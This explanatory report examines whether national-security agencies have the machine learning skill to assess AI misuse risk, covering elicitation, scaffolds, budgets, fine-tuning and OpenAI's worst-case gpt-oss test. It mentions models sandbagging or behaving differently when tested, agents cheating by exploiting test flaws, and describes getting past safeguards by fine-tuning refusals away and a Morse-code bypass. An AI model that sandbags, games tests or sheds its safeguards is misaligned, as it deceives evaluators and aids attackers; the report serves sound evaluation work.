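# Whether national-security agencies have the machine learning expertise that AI misuse assessment requires

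## What an AI misuse assessment has to establish

An AI misuse assessment is a judgement of how far an AI model could help people cause catastrophic harm, mainly with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. It requires both domain expertise and machine learning expertise. Domain expertise is knowledge of weapons, pathogens, attacks and the people who might use them. Machine learning expertise is practical skill in training, adapting, running and measuring AI models. National-security agencies have built up domain expertise over decades, much of it secret. It is far less clear whether they have enough machine learning expertise to judge what a particular model would add to an attacker's chances.

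*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For chemical and biological weapons, it looks to government bodies for knowledge of threat actors and past incidents, and to private organisations for technical understanding of the models. It also warns that AI developers may lack the domain expertise to assess some risks, because governments and others guard the relevant information closely.

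Several kinds of institution take part. Intelligence agencies gather secrets about adversaries and protect their own side's. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) does signals intelligence and protects classified networks. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), in the Federal Register, gives the NSA's director the final say on which AI models count as "covered frontier models". Weapons laboratories such as Los Alamos design and maintain nuclear warheads, overseen by the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Civilian testing institutes, which are outside the security services, examine models for governments. Britain's is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one, in the Commerce Department, was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and CAISI until autumn 2026, and is now CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation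 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also leads TRAINS, the interagency testing taskforce that NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) announced. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train the models and test them before release. Independent evaluators such as METR and SecureBio test other organisations' models.

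### Models, safeguards and tests

The models at issue are mostly large language models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model predicts its training text well, and the developer then trains it further to follow instructions. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data to change what it does. Many companies keep their weights private and let customers use the model over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run and fine-tune the model.

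Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. They include training that teaches the model to refuse certain requests and separate filters that screen questions and answers. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute have found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Assessors therefore sometimes ask for a reduced-safeguard model, a version with some or all refusals and filters removed.

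A model on its own only answers prompts, but a scaffold makes it an agent that can carry out multi-step tasks, such as searching a database and then running code on the results. A scaffold is software that gives the model tools, memory, repeated attempts or helper models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. The ultimate purpose of a misuse assessment is to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the other resources they have.

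### The steps of an assessment

To assess AI misuse, assessors have to design tests for a threat and then use the results to draw a conclusion about the real world. Either step can fail because they lack one kind of expertise, even if the other step goes well.

| Step | Expertise it needs | Error when that expertise is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a threat and an actor | Mainly domain; machine learning for what the actor could do with a model | Testers study an implausible attack, or imagine a user who asks one question and gives up |
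| Design tasks for the hard parts | Domain, with some machine learning | The test covers textbook knowledge that never held attackers back |
| Obtain the model and the right access | Machine learning | A refusal counts as inability, or an outdated model stands in for a new one |
| Draw out its abilities | Machine learning | The score is too low and reassures falsely |
| Grade the answers | Domain for correctness; machine learning for faults in automatic grading | Fluent but useless answers pass, or an agent gets credit for cheating |
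| Infer uplift | Both | Testers mistake a high score for danger, or a clumsy user's failure for safety |
| Project the result forward | Mainly machine learning; domain for the barriers that remain | The finding is out of date before anyone acts on it |

An AI misuse assessment begins with what NIST calls a threat profile: who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, which of those tasks the model could help with, and what the harm would be. For biological and chemical weapons, NIST's draft describes three actors outside governments: an organised violent group with some money, an individual with a doctorate or similar experience, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Weapons specialists and intelligence analysts are the people to judge what each could already do without AI. But NIST also asks how well the actor can use a model, including whether they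 could build tools around it, fine-tune it on private data, steal its weights or get round its safeguards. Someone who knows terrorist groups well but doesn't know much about models will probably cover that part of the profile in too little detail.

Testers cannot responsibly have a model help make a real weapon, so they have to use substitute tasks. In a close substitute, the model might help someone make a harmless agent with properties like those of a dangerous one. A looser substitute isolates a single difficult step, or poses a problem that experts think is much easier than the real attack. If the model fails at a necessary step or at the easier problem, that is evidence that it could not manage the whole attack, but success on the easier problem proves little. SecureBio builds its tests around single capabilities and then assembles a suite of them for each route of attack, as one of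 its staff explained in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. Choosing the steps takes someone who knows where real attempts fail. Writing the questions also takes knowledge of how models fail, because a question that today's models get wrong for an uninteresting reason, such as awkward formatting, is useless however well its writer knows virology. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that people who combine deep subject knowledge with familiarity with AI failures and skill in test design are rare, and that a crowd of less expert question-writers cannot replace them because the crowd mostly produces more easy and middling questions.

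The access that assessors have to a model determines what their results can mean. In one part of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how well novices and models handle biology problems on a computer, Zhang, Knight and colleagues scored a model's refusals as zero. That is reasonable for learning what the public product will give out, but it understates what the same model could do for a person who has got past the refusals.

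Specialists in other subjects often test models weaker than the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 academic papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. On an index of general capability, the median paper's model scored 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time of testing. That gap is wider than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Many of the testing dates were estimates; in the 746 papers that gave a date and had a usable score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Reasoning models can work through a problem at length before answering, but only about a fifth of the full-text articles on them disclosed whether that feature was on. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any study, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change, and they did not examine the work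 of security agencies. Their audit does show that people who know a subject well can easily run tests that reveal little about the best models of the day.

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do at a task. NIST tells evaluators to adjust the prompts, build scaffolds and fine-tune the model, and then to allow for any advantage in effort or resources that an attacker would have over them. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what a skilled, well-funded user could get from the same model, and it can be large. The UK AI Security Institute found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds built by outside developers raised average success on a software-engineering benchmark by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal scaffold, although the difference later narrowed. The institute employs elicitation specialists, but it acknowledges that its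 own results may generally underestimate models' maximum capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot in general rule out a given harmful capability. One of its examples is a system that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after the system's release.

Grading is simple when there is an answer key or a clear outcome, such as whether an agent broke into the target computer, but laboratory instructions are harder to grade. UK AISI uses AI models to score their feasibility on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means an essential component is missing. To check the scale, the institute had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory. Biologists have to decide which components are essential. It takes machine learning expertise to find out whether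 the grading model rewards answers that are confident but wrong, and to catch an agent that reached the goal by exploiting a flaw in the test, a form of cheating that CAISI's researchers discuss on their blog.

Inferring uplift from a model's test scores requires both kinds of expertise, and published studies show that high scores don't necessarily mean high uplift. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week laboratory trial that summer, in which 153 novices attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people given the internet and frontier models with the safety filters switched off completed the core sequence of tasks, compared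 with five of the 76 given only the internet.

This result does not rule out uplift. So few people finished that the trial could hardly have detected a moderate effect, and the AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the data afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect looks much bigger on computer-based problems. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it. UK AISI found that non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, and Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that novices also succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in the institute's internal studies.

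Some of the difference comes from manual skill, since a written plan does not teach anyone to keep cells alive, but some comes from how people used the models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often beat the assisted novices, which means the novices were not using all the ability available to them. One of the laboratory trial's organisers makes the same point about that trial in a METR (2026) post. The trial measured the model's ability and the participants' skill with it together, and 40% of participants never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped. The evidence, which concerns models from mid-2025, does not show that AI is no help at the bench, as a biologist might conclude from the completion rates, or that novices now have the equivalent of an expert helping them, as a machine learning researcher might conclude from the virology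 scores.

Misuse findings go out of date as new models are released. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. Assessors therefore need to estimate how long their findings will hold. One common measure for this is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. On UK AISI's cyber tasks, the time horizon doubled about every eight months or faster up to mid-2025. If a company keeps a model on its own servers, it can partly correct for a mistaken forecast by tightening the safeguards later. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so its assessors have to judge in advance how much other people's fine-tuning and scaffolds will add to its capabilities.

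### Using, building and measuring AI

Much of what governments call AI expertise has little to do with these steps. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes two American policies from June 2026 that call for different activities. Executive Order 14409 directed agencies to assess the cyber abilities of advanced models. Three days later, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directed the security services to speed up their own development and use of AI. An agency could be very good at developing and using AI and still struggle to assess a model's cyber abilities.

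An analyst who has a model summarise foreign documents needs to know when to trust the summary, and can stop once it is good enough. An engineer who trains a system to spot missile launchers in satellite photographs needs much more, including clean data, suitable hardware and a sound way to measure errors. The engineer also chooses the task and controls the model, and if the system misses half the launchers in trials, everyone can see that it does not work.

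Assessing another organisation's frontier model for misuse is difficult because the weights and training data may belong to a company, and the assessor is looking for the most that the model could do for a hostile user on tasks its developers tried to make it refuse. Poor testing is also hard to detect, since a low score looks the same whether the model lacks the ability or the tester failed to elicit it. Off-the-shelf benchmarks help only up to a point. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but notes that they cannot serve every purpose of an evaluation.

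Some of the skills used in an agency's other AI work carry over to misuse assessment. An engineer who has fine-tuned language models for an agency's own use is better prepared to fine-tune one for a test, and a team that builds agents for defensive cyber work will know a good deal about scaffolds. An image-recognition group may bring much less, and an agency that has given every analyst a chatbot has mainly gained people who can use one. Staff counts and AI budgets that don't separate these groups are weak evidence of whether an agency can measure a frontier model's capabilities.

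## Drawing out what a model can do

A model that fails a misuse test may lack the ability, or it may have refused, lost track of what it had already tried, run out of time, or given a correct answer in a format that the grading program rejected. Elicitation tries to rule out these other explanations. UK AISI, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, calls it "part science, part craft" and warns that current methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another.

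The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test score and what a skilled, well-funded user could get from it. It depends on the tester as much as on the model, so two laboratories can run the same model on the same tasks and end up with very different gaps. Nobody can measure the gap exactly, because nobody knows the best result any user could get. Evaluators can only improve the setup, rerun the test and see how much the score rises. A large rise means the earlier score was misleadingly low, though the new one may still be well below what the model can do.

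Researchers have known for years that a finished model usually has unused ability. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed the techniques of the time for drawing it out and sorted them into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding, picking the best of several answers, and generating data for further training. They measured each gain by how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold one. Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's results on models that are now obsolete, so the multiples are of little use today. Their concern about who could use the techniques has held up better, since many people besides the developer can afford to improve a model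 after its release.

### The techniques

The simplest technique is to write a better prompt, which can explain the goal, tell the model to split the task into parts, and include sample problems with good answers. UK AISI also gives models tools such as a command line, a programming environment or internet access. With tools, a model can run a program, read the error message and try again, instead of having to predict what the program would do.

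Some models use this freedom to build more tools. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests for AI, reports letting GPT-6 Astra run code while it played unfamiliar puzzle games. In a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would move.

Testers can also let a model work for longer. Developers measure this in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. A token budget caps how much the model may read and write in one attempt. Long attempts can exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. One remedy is compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary so the model can continue.

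Several copies of a model can work as a team, criticising one another's answers or trying the task separately while the scaffold picks the best result. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built such systems around an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. For one set of puzzles, separate agents wrote and tested their own solutions, and another agent inspected and revised them. For the interactive games, each agent tested guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. With nine hours, a single graphics card and no internet access, the games system scored 75.56 out of 100.

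Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component. This suggests that an agency can't solve the problem just by buying a standard scaffold.

### Finding out why a model failed

Much of the skill is in reading transcripts, the records of everything a model read, wrote and did during a run. Partial refusals are harder to spot than plain ones, because the model appears to cooperate but leaves out the difficult part. Testers can check for this by setting a harmless task of similar difficulty, or by running the original task on a version of the model with reduced safeguards. If the score rises sharply, the model was withholding work it could do.

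A broken setup can also show up as a tool that returns the same error every time, or a run that stops in the middle of a sensible plan. The model more likely lacks the ability if it understood the task, had working tools and plenty of budget, and still went wrong at the same step in run after run. A tester can confirm this by supplying the answer to that step and checking whether the model completes the rest, which also shows the weapons specialists exactly which step stops the model.

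These cases can be hard to tell apart, even for experts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on simple-looking puzzle games. In the attempts that staff read, the model spent a long time on each move, made little progress, and did not seem very bright.

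The cause was the software around the model. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a better score, but both scores came from the same model.

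OpenAI's staff distrusted the low score because they knew how the company had trained the model to use its memory and had seen it do well elsewhere. An outside biologist who sees a model struggle with a laboratory problem may not know either of these things. After reading a confused transcript, it would be natural for the biologist to conclude that the model cannot solve the problem.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) warns about sandbagging in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

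### How much the setup changes a score

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games in OpenAI's example, has become the clearest public demonstration of the elicitation gap. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal. They are scored on how many moves they need compared with people. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% in November 2026, on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same model scored 70.3% on the foundation's standard setup.

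Other models show gaps as large or larger. Claude Opus 5 officially scored 30.16%, but Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reached 99.95% with the same model and its own scaffold.

| Model | Plainer setup | Better setup | What the better setup added | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% | Retained reasoning and compaction | OpenAI |
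| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95% | An outside company's scaffold | ARC Prize; Strands Agents |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | An adapter for Google's models | Faisal |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | Retained reasoning and compaction | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | An adapter for OpenAI's models | Faisal |

Spending more does not make up for a poor setup. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. On the standard setup, the model scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off, 17.5% on the "low" setting, which was its worst result, and 62.7% at the highest level. On the adapted setup, it scored 96.7% with reasoning turned off. The 99.9% run on the adapted setup cost about $19,000, while the 62.7% run on the standard setup cost about $26,000. An assessor who kept the standard setup and paid for more reasoning would have raised the score but missed most of the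 possible improvement.

ARC Prize has a good reason to keep its standard setup, which makes comparisons fair by giving every company's model the same minimal interface. The foundation now publishes both the standard and adapted results. For misuse assessment, the adapted score is the better guide to what an attacker could get from the model, because an attacker has no reason to give up the memory features that come with the product.

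These gaps are probably not this large on every kind of test. The games take hundreds of moves, and a model that keeps forgetting what it has learned will play very badly. A model has much less to remember when it answers a single question about virology.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose that a model succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The probability that it fails all *n* attempts is 0.98^*n*, so its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^*n*. That chance is about 18% after 10 attempts, passes 50% at the 35th attempt, and reaches about 87% after 100.

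By the same arithmetic, a tester can easily miss the ability. Someone who runs the task five times will see only failures about 90% of the time. Even 100 attempts would produce no success in about 13% of cases, and a tester needs 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A report that a model failed every attempt therefore means very little unless it gives the number of attempts.

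In practice, a model's attempts at a task are seldom independent, because a model that misreads a problem will often misread it the same way again. Benchmark averages can hide this. An average of 2% may come from a model that solves every task 2% of the time, or from one that solves one task in fifty every time and never solves the others. The second model would still solve only 2% of the tasks if it had 100 attempts at each.

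In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), a paper on training hacking agents, the small open-weight model Qwen3-14B solved 2.0% of the challenges on one benchmark with a single attempt and 3.0% with two. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success on every challenge, the model would be expected to solve 3.96% with two attempts. A version with further training went from 7.7% to 9.6%, compared with 14.8% by the same calculation. In both cases, the second attempt was mostly spent on challenges that the model could not do or had already solved.

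Testers can get more out of repeated attempts by varying them. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AISI study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) invited models after each answer to either refine it or try something substantially different. A separate model ended the run if three answers in a row were essentially the same.

The 87% also applies only if the user can recognise a success. Someone trying to break into a computer quickly finds out whether an attempt has worked. It is much harder to tell which two of 100 sets of laboratory instructions are sound. A person who cannot tell, and has time to try only one, still has a 2% chance of success.

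An imperfect check helps, but less than one might expect. If the user can spot 90% of the sound instructions and wrongly accepts 10% of the bad ones, then on average 1.8 sound sets and 9.8 bad ones would pass, and a set chosen from those would work about 16% of the time. A biologist would have to judge whether a given attacker could check answers even that well. But the biologist has to know that the question matters, and won't learn that from a tester who reports only the chance of "at least one success".

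McFadyen and colleagues tested the value of feedback. In one version of the experiment, the software told the model whether each answer was correct. In the other, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved, so the model had to decide when to stop. Repeated submission helped on all five benchmarks in this comparison. Feedback on correctness helped most on a test of expert knowledge and one of software repair, where the model could use it to keep searching.

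### Computing budgets in cyber tests

Cyber tests provide the best public evidence on how much a model's budget of tokens or turns matters for a misuse risk. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, UK AISI and the security company Irregular each ran models released before and during November 2025 on a selection of their private hacking tasks. They allowed budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, with 50 million tokens per attempt at UK AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. UK AISI also used compaction, and Irregular used a similar method.

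Older models gained a little from larger token budgets, and newer ones kept improving. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. As an illustration, UK AISI suggests that a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to change an official judgement of its risk.

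The extra budget was not very expensive. UK AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in the hacking suite McFadyen and colleagues used would cost about $3,550 per model. A government can easily afford that, so a shortage of money is a poor reason for a small budget, at least for tests of this size. However, the experiment's samples were too small to determine exact success rates, and UK AISI could not say precisely how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model.

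UK AISI returned to the subject in *More compute, more capability* with newer models and more kinds of task. One test, a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. (This was a stricter time horizon than the usual one, since it required success 80% of the time.)

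These gains occur because the tokens an agent needs for hacking and software tasks rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, while the model gets a full attempt at the short ones.

Results also depend on whether testers spend their budget on one long attempt or many short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that many short attempts worked best on question-and-answer tests and worst on tasks where the model changes its surroundings as it goes, such as repairing software. A long attempt lets the model build on what it has already done. For an attack with many stages, 100 short attempts may therefore be a poor substitute for a single long one, even if the formula in the previous section suggests otherwise.

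None of these experiments covered biological weapons tasks. The closest was HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, on which every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. UK AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak. Biology done on a computer, where a program can score a design, may resemble hacking in this respect. Advice on laboratory work may be closer to the medical case, because the model cannot run the experiment. These comparisons are reasoned guesses, so an assessor should try several budgets before adopting one from cyber or medical tests.

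### What written guidance can teach

Agencies can use guidance from NIST, which published draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The draft is mainly for technical staff and covers, in order, setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It draws on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models with American AI companies. A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their analysis.

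UK AISI's own checklist covers elicitation in more detail. Its steps for researchers include setting a proper baseline, running a pilot study, looking for glaring failures and reporting techniques that did not work, so that colleagues do not waste time on them. It also includes the standard machine learning precaution of keeping the tasks used to improve a prompt or scaffold separate from those that count towards the score. Otherwise, the scaffold may be good at those particular tasks and little else.

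Documents like these can prevent careless mistakes, and a competent newcomer would do much better with them. They help less with failures nobody has seen before. UK AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms and has a working group to develop them. An agency that uses the checklist will still need someone who has read many transcripts.

### Asking too much of the attacker

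Better elicitation can also mislead if assessors forget which attacker they are assessing. A government laboratory may spend weeks on a scaffold, tell the model whenever it has found the right answer, and give it as many attempts as it needs. The result may be a fair estimate of what a hostile state could do, but it would overstate what most lone attackers could achieve. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, for example, many of the novices never gave the model an image.

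UK AISI uses elicitation experiments to represent attackers who differ in how well they can apply the techniques, whether they know the subject well enough to write good prompts and judge the answers, and how much computing they can pay for. McFadyen and colleagues similarly treat results at high budgets as informative about well-resourced actors and results at low budgets as informative about everyone else. If a report gives results across the full range of budgets, intelligence analysts can decide where in that range a particular group belongs.

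Irregular proposes a useful measure for this, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. At $10 an attempt, a model with a 2% success rate costs $500 per success. The figure is high when budgets are very small, because almost nothing works, and rises again when they are very large, because the model keeps spending on attempts that have already gone wrong. It also leaves out the consequences of failure outside a test, where a failed attack on a network may alert its defenders and a failed experiment can use up weeks and scarce materials.

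Attackers can, though, use systems that they couldn't build themselves. Strands Agents' scaffold is open source, and Faisal reports that the winning entries in the 2026 ARC competitions are too, and that they run offline. Running such a system takes far less skill than building one, which few people can do. Prices also fall, so an individual may fairly soon be able to afford what only a state would pay for today. For an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw, assessors should give more weight to the highly elicited score, even when they have an amateur attacker in mind.

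The best check on over-elicitation is to measure uplift directly, by watching people use the model. CAISSI is working on guidance for that as well. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft in November ("SI" stands for super intelligence), and comments are open until 22 February 2027. However, uplift studies are slow, and they measure the recruited users with the tools available at the time. A heavily elicited test gives earlier warning of what those users might manage once the tools improve.

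### Good tasks, poor elicitation

A weapons laboratory could write excellent tasks and still badly underestimate what a model can do. Suppose its specialists identify the steps at which real weapons programmes have failed and turn them into harmless substitute tasks. They test a new model through a plain interface, with its ordinary safeguards in place, a token budget copied from an older benchmark and five attempts at each task. The model scores close to zero, which looks right to the specialists because they know how hard the tasks are.

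Their skill at designing realistic tasks may even make the error worse. Such tasks tend to be long, so a model with a fixed token budget is more likely to run out before it finishes. The same budget would affect a quiz on textbook facts much less, but the quiz would be less informative about the threat.

The laboratory would also see slower progress than a well-equipped attacker would if it tested each new release on the same small computing budget, because newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones do. And if a developer tightened its safeguards between releases, the laboratory might mistake the extra refusals for a loss of knowledge.

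The laboratory could also overstate the danger. A specialist who writes the prompts knows which details matter and will steer the model away from mistakes that a novice would follow. If the model then succeeds, its success is partly due to the specialist, and the laboratory may report a danger from amateurs that does not yet exist.

*Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind AI evaluations, separates the claims that a reassuring result depends on. One is that anyone able to carry out the real attack must also be able to do the substitute task. Defending this claim requires people who understand the threat as well as an attacker does, and the laboratory has them. Another is that the testers drew out the model's abilities adequately. The specialists in this example could not defend that claim, and they might not realise they had made it. An official reading their report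 would see a carefully designed test and a score near zero.

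## Judging what further training could add

Good elicitation shows what a model can do in the form its developer released. A user who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, which may change its behavior considerably. Some customers of closed models can do the same through a fine-tuning service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites experiments by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning removed safeguards from both the open-weight Llama-2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. A company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training data and cut off suspicious customers, which a developer cannot do once it has published the weights.

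*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) tells developers to consider the whole range of variants that other people could make from a model. It treats ordinary test results as a lower bound and calls for a worst-case test before any open-weight release, in which the testers train the model themselves as an attacker might. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), there are already thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many users lack the skill or incentive to do this fine-tuning. Those users can still download a variant that someone more skilled has made.

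### What fine-tuning changes

There are two common ways to fine-tune a model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Both are usually better at changing how a model uses its knowledge than at giving it new knowledge.

Removing refusals is among the easiest changes. Teaching a model to answer in a particular format or use a particular tool is often manageable too. Teaching it new facts is less reliable, because it may learn to repeat them without being able to reason with them. Broad abilities, such as planning a long task and recovering from mistakes, generally take much more training than a small project can provide.

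If a model's score on a biology test rises from 5% to 40% after fine-tuning, an assessor has to work out why. The model may have learned some biology, or it may only have stopped refusing or learned what kind of answer the grading program accepts. Testers can separate these explanations by removing only the refusals from a copy of the original model, comparing that copy with the fine-tuned model, and testing both on problems unlike those in the training data.

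A score that doesn't rise is harder to interpret. The model may have reached its limit, or the training may have failed because of poor data, bad settings or a software fault. Someone who has trained many models will recognise some of these failures from how the scores moved during the run. A newcomer could easily miss them and report that the model cannot learn the task.

### Recovering a hidden ability

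To measure how well fine-tuning reveals abilities that prompting misses, researchers need a model whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained each model to answer like a strong model when the prompt contained a password and like a much weaker one when it did not. They then tried to recover the strong performance by fine-tuning, without using the password.

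On tasks with long answers, such as programming, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because each answer contains so little information. Demonstrations from one subject also tended to unlock performance in others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

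The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model often stayed well below its true ability, however many were used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Weapons specialists could be very useful because they can write correct demonstrations of steps that a machine learning researcher would get wrong. Demonstrations become less reliable if the model is better at the task than any available expert.

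Without demonstrations, testers can use reinforcement learning if they can tell which answers are right. In experiments, it worked on several tasks but depended on the model succeeding occasionally. In one method, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds. A model that is right once in 100 attempts would produce about six correct answers per round for the training to reinforce. One that is right once in 100,000 attempts would probably produce none in all 32,000. A locked model that imitated a very weak mathematician made poor progress at mathematics because it produced too few correct answers to reinforce.

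Greenblatt and colleagues also had trouble getting PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, to work. They knew the model had the ability, so they could tell that the method was at fault. An assessor who sees no improvement in an unfamiliar model cannot tell from that result alone whether the method failed or the model lacks the ability.

The models were small by today's standards, and their locks were artificial. In a separate toy experiment, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later. The study covers only abilities that the right prompt could have revealed, not what a long training run could add.

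### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI tried to measure what further training could add in 2025, before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who could not build a comparable model from scratch but had machine learning skill, good training software, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The researchers played this attacker, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning tools to make the model as capable as they could in biology and hacking.

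The researchers reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to almost zero without harming its general abilities. The trained model improved substantially in biology. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat the expert baseline. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had added training data aimed at that weakness.

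The relevant comparison for the release was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. The trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On four further tests from SecureBio, the two models performed about equally on average.

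The model's hacking improved much less. The researchers trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The gain on that test was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The trained model managed its time badly, had trouble with its tools and gave up on promising approaches.

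Wallace and colleagues could explain why further training improved the model more in biology than in hacking because they had trained it themselves. An outside assessor could not have learned the reasons from a table of scores. Most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and training the model to search the web. Neither helped with hacking, since the released model never refused those tasks and web searches seldom turned up anything useful. The remaining failures were mostly due to weak general skills as an agent, which gpt-oss had already had extensive training to improve.

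OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the trained model did not reach the High threshold in either field. OpenAI then released the weights.

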